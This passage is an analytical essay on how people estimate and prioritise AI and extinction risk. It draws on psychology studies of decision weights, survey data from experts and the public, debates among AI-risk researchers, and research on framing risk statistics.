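In all these studies, people read or heard how likely a loss was. Outside the laboratory, people often judge a risk by what has happened to them. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared the two situations in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*. People who learned about gambles by trying them gave rare outcomes less weight than their probability warranted, the opposite of what prospect theory predicts for described gambles. In later experiments, people chose repeatedly between a certain loss of 1 and a 1 in 20 chance of losing 20. They tended to prefer the certain loss at first, but the gamble after fewer than five rounds.

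Part of the explanation is that people try a gamble only a few times. Someone who takes a 10 percent risk five times has a 59 percent chance of never seeing the bad outcome, and may reasonably conclude that the outcome is rarer than it is. Barron and Ursino (2013) argue in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* that this sampling error does not explain the whole effect.

The same difference could divide people who think about AI. Someone who reads that experts put the risk at 10 percent has a description of it, while someone who has used AI at work for years has a long experience of nothing terrible happening. Those uneventful years are only weak evidence of safety. If a person thinks the risk per decade is equally likely to be 1 percent or 19 percent, which averages 10 percent, one safe decade should lower their estimate for the next decade to about 9.1 percent. Someone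 who goes by how safe those years felt may stop worrying long before the first decade ends.

Nobody has lived through human extinction, so past experience is always reassuring. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) suggests that governments may neglect extinction because people tend to deny risks that have never visibly occurred. It calls this instinct self-defeating, since nobody would be left to learn from the event.

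### One number, two responses

Two officials might agree that a disaster costing $1 trillion has a 10 percent chance of happening over the next century. The first uses typical decision weights and would pay up to about $170 billion to eliminate the risk. The second thinks in terms of annual risks and ignores any below 1 percent. A 10 percent risk per century is about 0.1 percent per year, so the second official would pay nothing. An expected-value calculation that ignores when the loss would occur supports paying up to $100 billion.

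Better estimates may not bring these officials closer together. If new evidence doubles the risk to 20 percent, the first official's limit rises to about $260 billion, but the second official still refuses to pay, because the annual risk is about 0.2 percent. The risk over the century would have to exceed 63 percent before the annual risk passed 1 percent.

Breaking the risk into parts can also increase disagreement, by making some people more worried and others less. Suppose an analyst splits a 10 percent risk into two dangers of about 5 percent each, AI systems that escape human control and AI systems that people misuse. An official with typical decision weights would give the whole risk a weight of 0.17, but gives the two dangers 0.11 each, or 0.22 in total. An official who ignores anything below 8 percent would take the whole risk seriously but dismisses both parts.

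### What people say about extinction

Decision weights describe how people choose when the question states the probability. When people set priorities for society, they may not use their own probability estimates at all. Between July 2022 and March 2024, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues studied this with 2,147 people in four online studies in the United States and one in China (*Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, 2026).

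One American study asked people to estimate, from 0 to 100 percent, the chance that humanity would go extinct in the next 100 years, "such that no human being will ever live anymore". The median estimate was 5 percent, the same as in a second American study of 185 people. The second study also asked how likely extinction would have to be for governments and society to make it their highest priority. The median threshold was 30 percent, and 71 percent of participants gave a threshold above their own estimate. In China, the median estimate was 15 percent and the median threshold was 40 percent, though chance could explain the differences between the two countries.

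The Americans cared about preventing extinction. About 92 percent thought humanity could reduce the risk at least slightly. The median participant believed that the world spent 2 percent of its income on preventing extinction and thought it should spend 11 percent. When the researchers asked about extinction alone, 63 percent agreed that preventing it should be the highest priority. At least a third of the group must therefore have agreed with this statement while also giving a threshold higher than their own estimate of the risk.

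People gave preventing extinction a lower priority when they compared it with other issues. When 251 Americans ranked eight issues, it came sixth on average, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. Participants disagreed more about how to rank extinction than about any other issue.

A threshold of 30 percent seems very high. Even counting only people alive today, a 5 percent chance of losing 8 billion lives within a century equals an expected 4 million deaths a year. But someone who thinks governments could do almost nothing to prevent extinction might sensibly demand a high probability before putting it first.

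### Two attempts to change priorities

Coleman and his colleagues then tried to change people's reasoning. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, half were first asked about a catastrophe that would kill everyone in a city of one million, and how likely it would have to be for preventing it to become society's top priority. The researchers hoped this would remind people how much worse extinction would be. The median threshold for extinction was 9.5 percent in this group and 20 percent in the other. Participants then compared preventing extinction with five other issues, on a scale from −3 (strongly favor the other issue) to +3 (strongly favor preventing extinction). The two groups averaged 0.64 and 0.54, a difference that could easily be chance.

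This result is weaker evidence than it looks for Coleman and colleagues' conclusion that people do not set priorities by comparing their estimate with their threshold. The city question reduced the share of people whose threshold was above their estimate from 75 to 63 percent, so the comparison changed for only about one person in eight. If all of them had moved a full point toward preventing extinction, the group's average would have risen by only 0.12. The actual difference was 0.10, so the result is consistent with both no effect and a substantial effect on those people.

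In the other experiment, 568 people either took a 10- to 15-minute course in expected-value reasoning or went straight to the questions. The course explained, for example, why it can be worth preparing for an unlikely volcanic eruption that could kill thousands of people. Most people who took the course solved the practice problems, and the researchers told the trained group to use the method in their answers. Their priorities were almost identical to those of the untrained group, with averages of −0.69 and −0.68. The median thresholds were also close, at 20 percent for the trained group and 22 percent for the untrained group.

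But the course lowered the median estimate of the probability of extinction from 12 to 5 percent. If people applied the method, the lower probability should have reduced the priority they gave to extinction, while more attention to the size of the loss should have raised it, so the two effects could have canceled out. Or people may have ignored the course when they compared extinction with healthcare or education.

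Coleman and his colleagues suggest that people's priorities are relatively fixed, but their control groups give some reason to doubt this. On the same scale, people who received no special question or training averaged 0.54 in the first experiment and −0.68 in the second, two months later. The second experiment also used a different question order and different participants. Whatever the cause, this gap is about twelve times the difference that the city question made.

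### Why estimates and priorities come apart

Earlier research also found only a loose connection between people's estimates of a risk and the priority they want it given. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a July 2018 survey of 395 Americans, whose median estimate of extinction within 100 years was again 5 percent. People with higher estimates wanted the government to give the problem more priority, but the correlation was only 0.18, so differences in estimates accounted for about 3 percent of the variation in priorities. Careless answers probably weakened the correlation, since 49 people volunteered that they rarely or never thought about human extinction.

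Part of the reason may be what people imagine when they hear "extinction". *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019) found that people do not consider extinction uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone. They feel strongly for the victims, who are about as numerous in both cases, and tend to overlook the future that only extinction would prevent. More people saw extinction as uniquely bad after reading that the future would be extraordinarily good. A longtermist and a member of the public may therefore agree that the risk is 10 percent but disagree greatly about how much humanity would lose.

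### Why forecasters who disagreed agreed about money

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament shows the opposite combination, in which people disagreed about the risk but wanted similar things. The typical AI expert put the risk of extinction from AI about eight times as high as the typical superforecaster did. The organizers also surveyed participants before and after the tournament about how they would divide three kinds of resources:

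- an additional $10,000 for avoiding existential risks;
- the time of 100 new researchers who could work effectively in many fields;
- $50 billion for avoiding catastrophic risks, in a world where nobody was yet spending anything on them.

Superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share of all three, except that after the tournament the superforecasters gave nuclear weapons the largest share of the $50 billion and AI the second largest.

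Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute suggest that this exception reflects the difference between a total budget and additional money. The superforecasters may have thought that nuclear risk deserved more money overall, but that an additional dollar would do more good on AI risk because it had received so little. People answering the $50 billion question had to imagine that nobody had spent anything on either risk, which removed that advantage.

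The exception might also arise because the $10,000 was for existential risks and the $50 billion was for catastrophic ones. The superforecasters thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction by 2100, but only about half as likely to kill a tenth of humanity. They could therefore have put AI first for the $10,000 and nuclear weapons first for the $50 billion without considering existing budgets. Neither explanation is complete, because the same group had given AI the largest share of the $50 billion before the tournament. Months of debate about the risks may have changed their minds.

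The eightfold disagreement makes the agreement about AI seem more surprising than it is. If one forecaster's estimates for AI, nuclear weapons and pandemics are all eight times lower than another's, both should divide a fixed fund the same way, because the relative sizes of the risks are the same. They could still disagree about how large the fund should be, but the three questions didn't cover that, since participants could not move money to healthcare or return it to taxpayers. The shared ranking also doesn't show that the two groups wanted the same budgets, because a group can put AI first with 30 percent of the money or with 70 percent.

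Because superforecasters and experts agree, a foundation that has already decided to spend its money on existential risk can fund work on AI without choosing between their estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* offers no easy way to choose, because it found the two groups about equally accurate on 38 questions that had answers by mid-2025.

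### Changing minds about AI

If people's priorities closely followed their probability estimates, an event that raised their estimates of AI risk should also raise the priority they give it. Greg Kestin and Nate Soares looked for both changes at a Harvard event on March 11, 2026. Soares, who runs a research institute that warns about superhuman AI, gave a 13-minute talk on why such AI could cause human extinction. Kestin, a physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes before the audience asked questions. About 180 people attended, and 89 completed the same survey before and after the event.

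*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the median estimated chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 40–60 percent to 60–80 percent. Most people did not change their answer, but a third raised it. The increase was largest among people who had previously heard only a little about the subject: 60 percent of them raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten people who called themselves experts, eight kept their estimates and two lowered them.

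The survey also asked people whether they agreed that the world should make preventing extinction from AI a priority, as it does with pandemics and nuclear war. After the talk, agreement rose from 93 percent, already close to the maximum, to 96 percent, and strong agreement rose from 73 to 85 percent. People apparently don't need to think a disaster is likely before they call it a priority. Before the talk, only 57 percent of the group put the risk at 40 percent or higher, so at least 36 percent of the group must have agreed with the statement while putting the risk below 40 percent.

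The audience had chosen to attend a talk about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, so they do not represent Harvard, let alone the public. In earlier surveys, 70 percent of American voters and about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates agreed with the same statement. There was no comparison group, and the audience filled in the second survey right after hearing an advocate, which may have led some to give the answer he wanted. Agreeing with the statement also did not require anyone to give up anything, so many who agreed might still rank AI risk below healthcare, as Coleman's participants did with extinction.

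Vivid stories may affect priorities more than numbers do, but the results depend on the subject. In an experiment for *The As-If Machine* (2026), people worked with an AI system to write stories about their own lives under different government policies. The stories concerned science funding and satellite cybersecurity, not the dangers of AI. Writing them made both issues feel closer than reading a standard description did, by similar amounts (0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations). Policy attitudes shifted by 0.54 standard deviations for satellites but only 0.16 for science funding, so making a risk feel close is not always enough to change what people want done about it.

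People's wider beliefs about the future may also matter more than a probability. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* reports that about a third of Americans expect the world to end in their lifetime. In its main study of 1,409 people, beliefs about the end of the world helped predict how much risk people would tolerate and whether they supported extreme action against global dangers, including technological ones. This study cannot show that the beliefs caused these differences.

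According to IFLScience's *Nearly a third of Americans believe that the world will end*, the "extreme" actions were imposing martial law, overthrowing the government and spending 10 percent of US GDP on the risk. Yet the median American in Coleman's study wanted the world to spend 11 percent of its income on preventing extinction. A budget of about the same size can seem extreme when it is listed with martial law but moderate when people enter a percentage themselves.

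Expecting extinction could make people less willing to pay for prevention. *The Paradox of Doom* argues that people who raise their estimate of the risk will probably become more impatient, because they have less reason to invest in a future that may not arrive. The size of this effect depends on how soon they expect the catastrophe. A constant risk of 10 percent per century reduces the expected value of a benefit 30 years away by only about 3 percent, while a risk of 10 percent per decade reduces it by 27 percent. A 3 percent reduction is a poor reason to neglect prevention, but a 27 percent reduction could make a safety program that takes 30 years look much less attractive. The higher risk would also be a strong reason to look for a program that works sooner.

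## What it means to say a risk is overestimated

Because probability estimates, priorities and budgets so often come apart, "people overestimate this risk" is an ambiguous complaint. Suppose an economist named Ana puts the chance of an AI catastrophe that kills everyone at 10 percent. The typical member of a research group puts it at 30 percent, and the world spends $100 million a year on prevention. When Ana says that the group overestimates the risk, she could mean any of these claims:

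- The group's probability is higher than the evidence supports.
- The group's probability is higher than hers.
- The group gives the probability too much weight in its decisions.
- The problem gets too much money and labor, so some of it would do more good elsewhere.
- The problem gets too much attention.

Suppose Ana puts the risk at 10 percent and says that a group putting it at 30 percent overestimates it. She could mean that the group's estimate is higher than hers, which is certainly true, or that it is higher than the evidence supports, which may not be. If the evidence supports 25 percent, the group is 5 points too high, but Ana is 15 points too low. If it supports 40 percent, both estimates are too low. Most speakers don't separate the two claims, because they think their own estimate fits the evidence best. A listener needs some further reason to trust Ana's estimate over the group's.

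Ana may overweight her estimate of the risk more than the group overweights its own. If both have the typical decision weights from prospect theory, the group treats its 30 percent as 33 percent, and she treats her 10 percent as 17 percent.

Ana's estimate also gives little support to a budget cut. Suppose that raising spending by 1 percent lowers the risk by 0.01 percent of its size, which Charles Jones considered a plausible minimum. Adding $10 million to the present $100 million would then lower a 10 percent risk to 9.99 percent and save, on average, 800,000 of the 8 billion people alive today, at $12.50 per life. At the group's estimate of 30 percent, the cost would be about $4 per life. GiveWell's recommended charities need about $5,000 to save a life, so at Ana's estimate they would do better only if the extra money were over 400 times less effective than assumed here. But if nobody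 can find a project that works, even the present budget is too high, whatever the risk.

The attention a risk gets is separate from the money spent on it. Newspapers might print a story about AI doom every day while only a few hundred people work on preventing it. Robin Hanson's complaint about the "fans" of AI safety was partly about attention. Ana could believe, without contradiction, that the risk is 10 percent, that newspapers write about it too much, and that researchers need more funding.

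| What "overestimated" means | Is it true in Ana's case? | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Higher than the evidence supports | Unknown | Records of similar events, tested theories, or earlier events that the two sides predict differently |
| Higher than the speaker's estimate | Yes | Asking both sides about the same event, period and condition |
| Too much weight in decisions | Perhaps, but more so for Ana | Their choices about risks of known size |
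| Too many resources at the margin | No, unless more money achieves almost nothing | Results of actual projects, compared with the best other uses of the money |
| Too much attention | Possibly | Counts of news stories and officials' time, and evidence of what they displace |

When Rohin Shah said in 2020 that longtermists overestimated AI risk, he meant that their probabilities were too high. He did not claim that the world was spending too much on the risk. A reader of an AI Impacts article about the arguments for AI risk could not tell whether it was about a possible catastrophe or a likely one, and wrote that most arguments they heard were about whether the risk is below 20 percent or above 50. Someone who puts the risk below 20 percent could say that people who put it above 50 overestimate it, and still think the danger is worth working hard on.

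### What longtermists believed

Shah's claim about other longtermists is one that a survey can check. In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the institute that Nate Soares runs, sent two questions to about 117 people who studied long-term AI risk at places such as OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI. He asked how likely it was that the future would be drastically less valuable than it could have been:

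- because humanity did not do enough technical AI safety research;
- because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them wanted or intended.

Forty-four people answered. The median answer was 20 percent for the first question and 30 percent for the second, and the means were about 30 and 40 percent. A 10 percent estimate was well below the group's typical answer, as Shah had supposed.

The real gap was probably wider, because Shah's 10 percent assumed that longtermists would do nothing more, while most of Bensinger's respondents presumably counted on some further work. With that work included, Shah estimated 5 percent, and later about 9 percent. But Bensinger's question covered more than disasters. One respondent pointed out that a future could be far better than the present and still drastically worse than it might have been. This respondent answered 20 percent as a compromise and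 would have given a lower figure for outright destruction alone.

Other researchers surveyed 75 people from an overlapping set of organizations and got a median of only 10 percent and a mean of 23 percent. Their question covered every existential catastrophe due to AI, including misuse, so the answers should have been higher than the answers to Bensinger's.

Several differences between the surveys may help explain why Bensinger's respondents gave higher estimates. Five of the 27 people who told him where they worked were from MIRI, compared with one of 43 in the other survey. MIRI staff gave a median answer of 70 percent to his second question, but people from the other organizations still gave a median of 26 percent. Respondents to the other survey also chose from a list with 14 options below 10 percent and only two above 90 percent, which Bensinger thought would make low answers seem more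 normal. His respondents may also have known that he considered the risk high.

One question in the second survey matches Shah's condition. When respondents imagined that longtermists and like-minded groups would do no further work on AI safety or governance, their median estimate rose to 25 percent. Shah had put this risk at 10 percent and later at roughly 15, counting only AI systems that work against people's intentions. So even in the less pessimistic survey, the median estimate was higher than his.

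A typical answer describes such a divided group poorly. Estimates from Bensinger's respondents ranged from about 2 percent to 98 percent. In 2017 he had predicted that at least 80 percent of the safety researchers at five organizations would put the risk from unsolved technical problems above 10 percent. Of the 19 respondents who best fitted this description, 11 (58 percent) did, and he conceded that he should have hedged more. Shah would have had little reason to tell the other eight that they overestimated the risk, because they roughly agreed with him.

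### The complaint that published estimates are too low

Bensinger had the opposite complaint about the same community. In 2021, a draft report by Joe Carlsmith put the risk of existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5 percent. Bensinger objected that this meant being 95 percent confident that no such catastrophe would occur. He also wrote that effective altruists "have a track record of low-balling probabilities" in public.

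One of Bensinger's examples was a 2017 summary by 80,000 Hours, which put the risk of a severe catastrophe from machine intelligence within a century between 1 and 10 percent. He believed that most specialists were above 10 percent, which would put the typical expert's estimate outside the charity's range. Another was a 2016 essay in which the grantmaker Holden Karnofsky gave transformative AI a chance of "at least 10%" within 20 years. A lower bound may be enough to justify a grant, but readers tend to remember it as the estimate.

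Bensinger suggested several reasons why people publish low numbers. Scientists may call a risk unlikely but worth attention to sound sober, because calling it likely would make them sound alarmist. Some people may fear causing a panic or being blamed for one, and others may not want to spend weeks defending an unusual view. One commenter noticed that they unintentionally gave lower probabilities than usual for the arrival of powerful AI when talking to people who might find high numbers off-putting.

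Shyness cannot explain all of the lower estimates. Another commenter had collected about 15 earlier estimates, and Bensinger's results were around the fourth highest. Some of the lower ones came from anonymous surveys, in which nobody had a reputation to protect.

Carlsmith replied that he was trying to give his best guess, and that raising an estimate to be cautious distorts it as much as lowering it to seem reasonable. He also doubted that safety researchers were comparable to climate scientists, because people who already worry about AI are more likely to join the field. He was unsure of his 5 percent estimate and gave a range from 0.1 to 40 percent. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Soares agreed that the risk was at least 5 percent but considered the number "much too low."

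According to the EA Crux Project's *Carlsmith's Six-Premise Argument*, Carlsmith has since raised his estimate above 10 percent because AI improved faster than he expected. Anyone who told him in 2021 that 5 percent was too high was therefore pushing him away from his later estimate. Still, 5 percent may have been a reasonable reading of the evidence at the time, since he raised it in response to new information.

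Shah and Bensinger could both be right. If longtermists privately believe the risk is 30 percent but publish 10 percent, their publications understate what they believe, as Bensinger says, and someone who puts the risk at 10 percent is also right that longtermists believe in a higher risk than he does. A newcomer who has seen only the published figures will be puzzled to hear him say that the community overestimates the risk, because his estimate matches the published one.

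### When 50 percent means "I don't know"

Survey answers can also be higher than what people believe. Fischhoff and De Bruin (1999), in *Fifty-fifty=50%?*, examined why too many people answer 50 percent in surveys about unlikely events, such as dying from breast cancer. They concluded that some people who have to fill in a blank write "50" to mean "fifty-fifty", as in having no idea. The excess vanished when people chose from a printed scale.

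In *Measuring risk perceptions*, Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2012) tested this explanation by asking 1,020 people to estimate their chance of living or dying in the next ten years. They then asked whether the answer was a good estimate or the person didn't know. People who answered 50 percent were more likely than others to say they didn't know. Among people who didn't know, answers were also less closely related to age and illnesses, and so less informative about the actual risk.

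A few such answers can greatly inflate an average. The Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Adolescent Risk and Vulnerability* (2001) puts an American adolescent's chance of dying within a year at 0.08 percent. Suppose 95 of 100 teenagers give this answer and the other five write 50 percent because they have no idea. The average is then about 2.6 percent, more than 30 times the true risk, although none of them believes that figure and the median is still 0.08 percent.

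Fischhoff, Bruine de Bruin and Parker (2010), in *Adolescents' perceived risk of dying*, report that adolescents greatly overestimate their chance of dying soon, although they are accurate or only moderately optimistic about many other important events. Mind Hacks' *Teenagers* (2010), a summary of the research, notes that more teenagers than expected answered 50 percent and suggests that many of them meant "I don't know."

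The same habit of writing 50 percent to mean "no idea" could raise average estimates of AI risk. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the mean for the general question about extinction or disempowerment was about 16 percent and the median was 5 percent. If one researcher in ten had answered this way, those answers would account for 5 percentage points of the mean. They would have moved the median much less, which is one reason to prefer it. In a group that considers catastrophe very likely, the same answers would lower the average.

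AI researchers probably answer "50 percent" to mean "I don't know" less often than the public does. Bruine de Bruin, Fischhoff and colleagues (2000), in *Verbal and Numerical Expressions of Probability*, studied what makes such answers more common, and later work links them to difficulty with numbers. Several of Bensinger's respondents also answered 50 percent to at least one of his questions, but some gave detailed reasons that suggest they meant more than "I don't know". One had included the possibility that human preferences are so incoherent that an AI could only reshape them and then satisfy the new ones.

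A better answer format only partly helps. Bruine de Bruin and Carman (2018), in *Measuring Subjective Probabilities*, randomly assigned 5,366 Dutch adults to type a number or click on a line from 0 to 100 percent. For some of those using the line, the area they clicked was then magnified. Both kinds of line reduced the number of people who answered exactly 50 percent. But in earlier comparisons for *What Number is "Fifty-Fifty"?* (Bruine de Bruin, Fischbeck and colleagues, 2002), people who would have written "50" seemed to pick numbers from anywhere on the line. If their answers are spread evenly, they still average 50 percent, so the group's mean is as inflated as before, and without the peak at 50 their ignorance is harder to detect. Asking people directly whether they know would be more useful.

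Some scales also bias the answers. Critics said an older scale that magnified the range from 0 to 1 percent pushed people toward low answers, and Bensinger said much the same about the list with 14 options below 10 percent.

### How many problems can each cost a tenth of the future?

One argument that people overestimate AI risk does not depend on survey data. In his 2019 conversation with AI Impacts, Paul Christiano recommended a low prior for any claim that a single problem reduces the expected value of the future by a tenth. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim before examining the particular evidence for it. If Christiano is right, people who evaluate the arguments about AI without first asking how often anything is that harmful will tend to overestimate the risk.

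He reasoned that many such losses together would leave no value. If *n* independent problems each remove 10 percent of the value the others leave, 0.9ⁿ of the original value remains.

| Number of 10 percent losses | 1 | 3 | 7 | 10 | 22 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value that remains | 90% | 73% | 48% | 35% | 10% | 1% |

Seven such problems would leave almost half of the future's value, and a world like that is not absurd. A reader of Rohin Shah's newsletter gave a more extreme example, in which ten death stars approach Earth and each would destroy 90 percent of the remaining value. The first reduces it from 100 to 10, the second from 10 to 1, and the third from 1 to 0.1. Very little is left after all ten, but the value never reaches zero, so many large risks can exist together.

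The objection refutes the claim that no value would remain, but the number of large problems is still limited. Anyone who thinks that humanity will on average keep at least half of its potential can believe in at most six independent losses of 10 percent, since a seventh would leave less than half. If the threshold is a tenth instead of half, the limit is 21.

The right prior then depends on which list a problem is drawn from. If people have warned about 600 things that might ruin the future and at most six are this harmful, a problem picked at random has at most a 1 percent chance of being one of the six. But if only 20 of the 600 could plausibly affect all of humanity permanently, and those 20 include all six, the chance for a problem picked from the 20 could be as high as 30 percent. AI belongs on the shorter list, because a technology that could outperform people at everything is an obvious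 candidate for changing the whole future. The argument is therefore a good reason to doubt an alarming claim about some minor technology, but a much weaker reason to doubt a 10 percent estimate for AI.

Christiano allowed for large losses from other causes. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he guessed that failing to align AI makes the future 10 or 20 percent worse in expectation, and called this a minority of the total amount by which humanity will fall short of its potential. That implies a total shortfall of more than 20 percent on his lower figure and more than 40 percent on his higher one.

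Eliminating one large risk does less good when other large risks remain. If AI is the only 10 percent risk, eliminating it raises the expected value of the future from 90 to 100 percent of its potential, a gain of 10 points. If AI is one of seven such risks, eliminating it raises the expected value from about 48 to 53 percent, a gain of 5 points. Someone who considers AI alone can therefore be right about the 10 percent and still overestimate the benefit of eliminating the risk.

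But this is a poor reason to give up on all seven. Another reader of the newsletter compared the situation to the O-ring theory in economics, which describes products that are worth little unless every part works. If each of three risks were certain to destroy the future, only removing all three would save it. With seven losses of 10 percent, solving any one problem alone would gain about 5 points, and these separate gains add up to 37, but solving all seven together would gain 52. This reader concluded that Christiano's argument might justify moving some effort from AI to other existential risks, but not leaving the field.

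These calculations assume that the risks are independent. If AI, engineered pandemics and nuclear war would all cause catastrophe in the same tenth of possible futures, those in which governments cannot cooperate, the total risk from all three is only 10 percent. Many more such risks could then coexist, but removing just one would leave the total at 10 percent.

### Comparing estimates with death statistics

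The claim that people overestimate a risk is easiest to test when somebody has counted the deaths. The classic study is *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues, 1978). In one of its experiments, 74 people estimated how many Americans died each year from each of 40 causes. For scale, the researchers told one group that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other that electrocution killed 1,000.

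Lichtenstein and colleagues used "overestimate" in two ways. The first compared people's estimates with the death statistics. By this measure, people overestimated rare causes of death and underestimated common ones. In the group that was told the annual number of motor vehicle deaths, the change from overestimating to underestimating came at about 800 deaths a year. The second compared estimates with a curve through all the answers, which shows what people typically said about a cause of a given frequency. The two measures can disagree, as these estimates from the same group show.

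| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Typical estimate | Compared with the statistics | Compared with the curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox vaccination | 8 | 38 | Too high | Low |
| Tornado | 90 | 688 | Too high | High |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 | Too low | High |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | Too low | Low |

People guessed less than half the true number of homicides. Lichtenstein and colleagues still listed homicide among the most overestimated causes of death, because the guesses were higher than the roughly 4,000 that the curve predicts for a cause that common. A politician would therefore be wrong to cite the study as evidence that voters think murder is more common than it is.

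Neither measure is available for an AI catastrophe, since there are no deaths to count and no curve to draw. The finding that people overestimate rare causes of death applies to AI only if we already know that the risk is small, which is the point in dispute. People still sometimes cite it as a reason to discount fears about new technologies. Lichtenstein and colleagues suspected that the same biases affect judgments about hazards without good statistics, perhaps even more strongly, but they had no data on their two examples, genetic engineering research and nuclear waste.

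The size of the errors also depended on which number people had seen first. Those shown the figure of 50,000 motor vehicle deaths gave higher estimates for 34 of the 41 causes than those shown the figure of 1,000 electrocutions. Neither group had learned anything about tornadoes or diabetes, but the amount of overestimation a researcher found would have depended on which group they tested.

Warning people about their errors did not help. Lichtenstein and colleagues showed new participants pairs of causes of death that earlier participants had badly misjudged, along with the earlier answers, and asked them to do better. Some also read an explanation of how publicity and vivid memories distort such judgments. On average, 54 percent of those who read it came closer to the truth than the earlier answer, compared with 52 percent of the others. Telling a group that it overestimates dramatic dangers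 may therefore change its estimates very little, even if the criticism is correct.

### Too much attention, or too high a probability

Lichtenstein and colleagues blamed some of the errors on newspapers. Homicide killed 23 percent fewer people than suicide, but the local paper reported 9.6 times as many homicides as suicides and gave them 15 times as much space. Many later writers took this as proof that people overestimate whatever is in the news.

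Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, checked this conclusion by combining the original results with two later studies, from Germany and Switzerland, that had also measured both news coverage and people's estimates. In all three countries, the media gave too much coverage to dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and tornadoes, and too little to quiet ones, such as diabetes. But only the American participants of 1978 overestimated the dramatic causes relative to the quiet ones. Together, the three studies gave moderate evidence that people's estimates do not have this bias.

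Pachur found that people's estimates followed the deaths they knew of among their own family, friends and acquaintances much more closely than the news. Even in 1978, readers discounted what they read. The group in the table above estimated that there were only 1.3 times as many homicides as suicides, although their newspaper had reported nearly ten times as many.

A risk can therefore get too much attention even if nobody overestimates its probability, so heavy news coverage of AI is weak evidence that the public overestimates the danger. AI could still be an exception. No one has died in an AI takeover, so people cannot check the news against what has happened to people they know, as they can with cancer or car accidents, and they may rely more on the media. Researchers could test this by asking the same people for their estimates before and after a month of heavy coverage, and by asking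 separately how much they had thought about the subject.

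## Ways of presenting risk that support consistent priorities

Warning people about their errors barely improved their estimates in Lichtenstein's experiments, so presenting the risk differently may work better. A presentation that makes everyone spend more on preventing AI catastrophes isn't necessarily an improvement, because some people may already have been spending enough. People should make the same choice when they read equivalent descriptions, and their choices should change when the facts change. A red "danger" sticker on every risk might produce the same response from everyone, but it wouldn't help them set priorities because it wouldn't distinguish large risks from small ones.

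### Giving both sides of the number

The usual advice for avoiding framing effects is to give the chance of harm and the chance of safety together, as in "a 10 percent chance of catastrophe and a 90 percent chance of no catastrophe." Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023) recommend this in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* to anyone who explains statistics to the public. Gigerenzer (2014) argues that it lets doctors avoid choosing a frame.

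Armstrong, Schwartz and colleagues (2002), in *Effect of Framing as Gain versus Loss on Understanding*, tested the effect of framing on 451 people waiting for jury duty in Philadelphia. Each person saw graphs of survival, graphs of deaths, or both, and decided whether to have preventive surgery. Peng, He and colleagues (2013), in *Differences in Simulated Doctor and Patient Medical Decision Making*, report that people who saw only deaths were less likely to want surgery than those in either of the other groups, so people who saw both graphs chose much like those who saw survival alone.

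Peng and colleagues found the same pattern among 404 first-year medical students in China. The students rated their preference between two treatments on a scale from 1 (certainly radiation) to 6 (certainly surgery). Of 100 patients, surgery killed 50 immediately but left 40 alive after five years, while radiation killed nobody immediately but left 20 alive after five years.

| Average answer | Survival figures | Both | Death figures |
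|---|---|---|---|
| Advising a patient | 3.41 | 3.03 | 2.16 |
| Choosing for themselves | 2.64 | 2.56 | 2.28 |

Giving both sides therefore does not guarantee a reaction halfway between the two frames. If the same happens with AI, people who read "10 percent catastrophe, 90 percent no catastrophe" may respond almost as calmly as those who read only the 90 percent. The main advantage is that every audience gets the same statement, so investors and regulators do not form different impressions from hearing different halves of it. The students were much more sensitive to wording when they advised someone else. Officials usually decide on other people's behalf, so they may need the full statement more than patients do.

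It is less clear whether people understand two-sided statements better. Armstrong and colleagues reported that people who saw both graphs answered questions about them significantly more accurately than those who saw only the graph of deaths. A later review, *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information*, describes the difference as slight and not significant. DeKay found that complete descriptions still leave a framing effect of about ten percentage points in the disease problem.

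Describing the effect of a safety program takes similar care. A program that lowers a risk from 10 to 9 percent cuts it by a tenth, or by one percentage point. Another program might cut a 1 percent risk in half, or by half a percentage point. The second cut sounds five times as large, but the first program removes twice as much risk. The review *Describing treatment effects to patients* found that people preferred active treatments more when they read about relative rather than absolute reductions.

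I.M. Matters' *Risk framing alters perception of benefit* (2011) reports that researchers mailed surveys to every doctor in Geneva and to 1,121 recent hospital patients, asking them to judge a new drug. The survival rate was 96 percent with the new drug and 94 percent with the old one. Doctors and patients were about equally prone to framing, and both judged the drug most accurately when they read the survival rates, the death rates and the relative reduction in deaths together. This is better evidence than a shift toward caution would be, because the researchers measured whether people judged the drug correctly.

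More information can also change choices without making them more consistent across wordings. Gong, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *How to Best Convey Information About Intensive/Comfort Care*, asked 572 hospital patients and relatives in China to choose between intensive care and comfort care for an extremely premature baby. After they read a detailed description of the treatments, support for intensive care fell by 9 to 13 percentage points, whether the outcomes were worded as survival or death. The gap between the two wordings shrank from 4 points to less than half a point in one version of the question, but only from 7 points to 6 in another.

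### Using the same denominator

People have trouble comparing chances written as "1 in X" because a larger X means a smaller risk. Schneider and colleagues warn that some readers think 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. Studies conflict on how the format affects the way people judge a single risk. Schneider and colleagues cite research in which 1 in 20 seems less risky than 10 in 200. Stefania Pighin and colleagues (2011) found the opposite in medical examples, where people judged "1 in X" to be more likely than the same chance written with larger numbers. Miroslav Sirota and colleagues (2014) confirmed Pighin's finding, but the effect was smaller than first reported.

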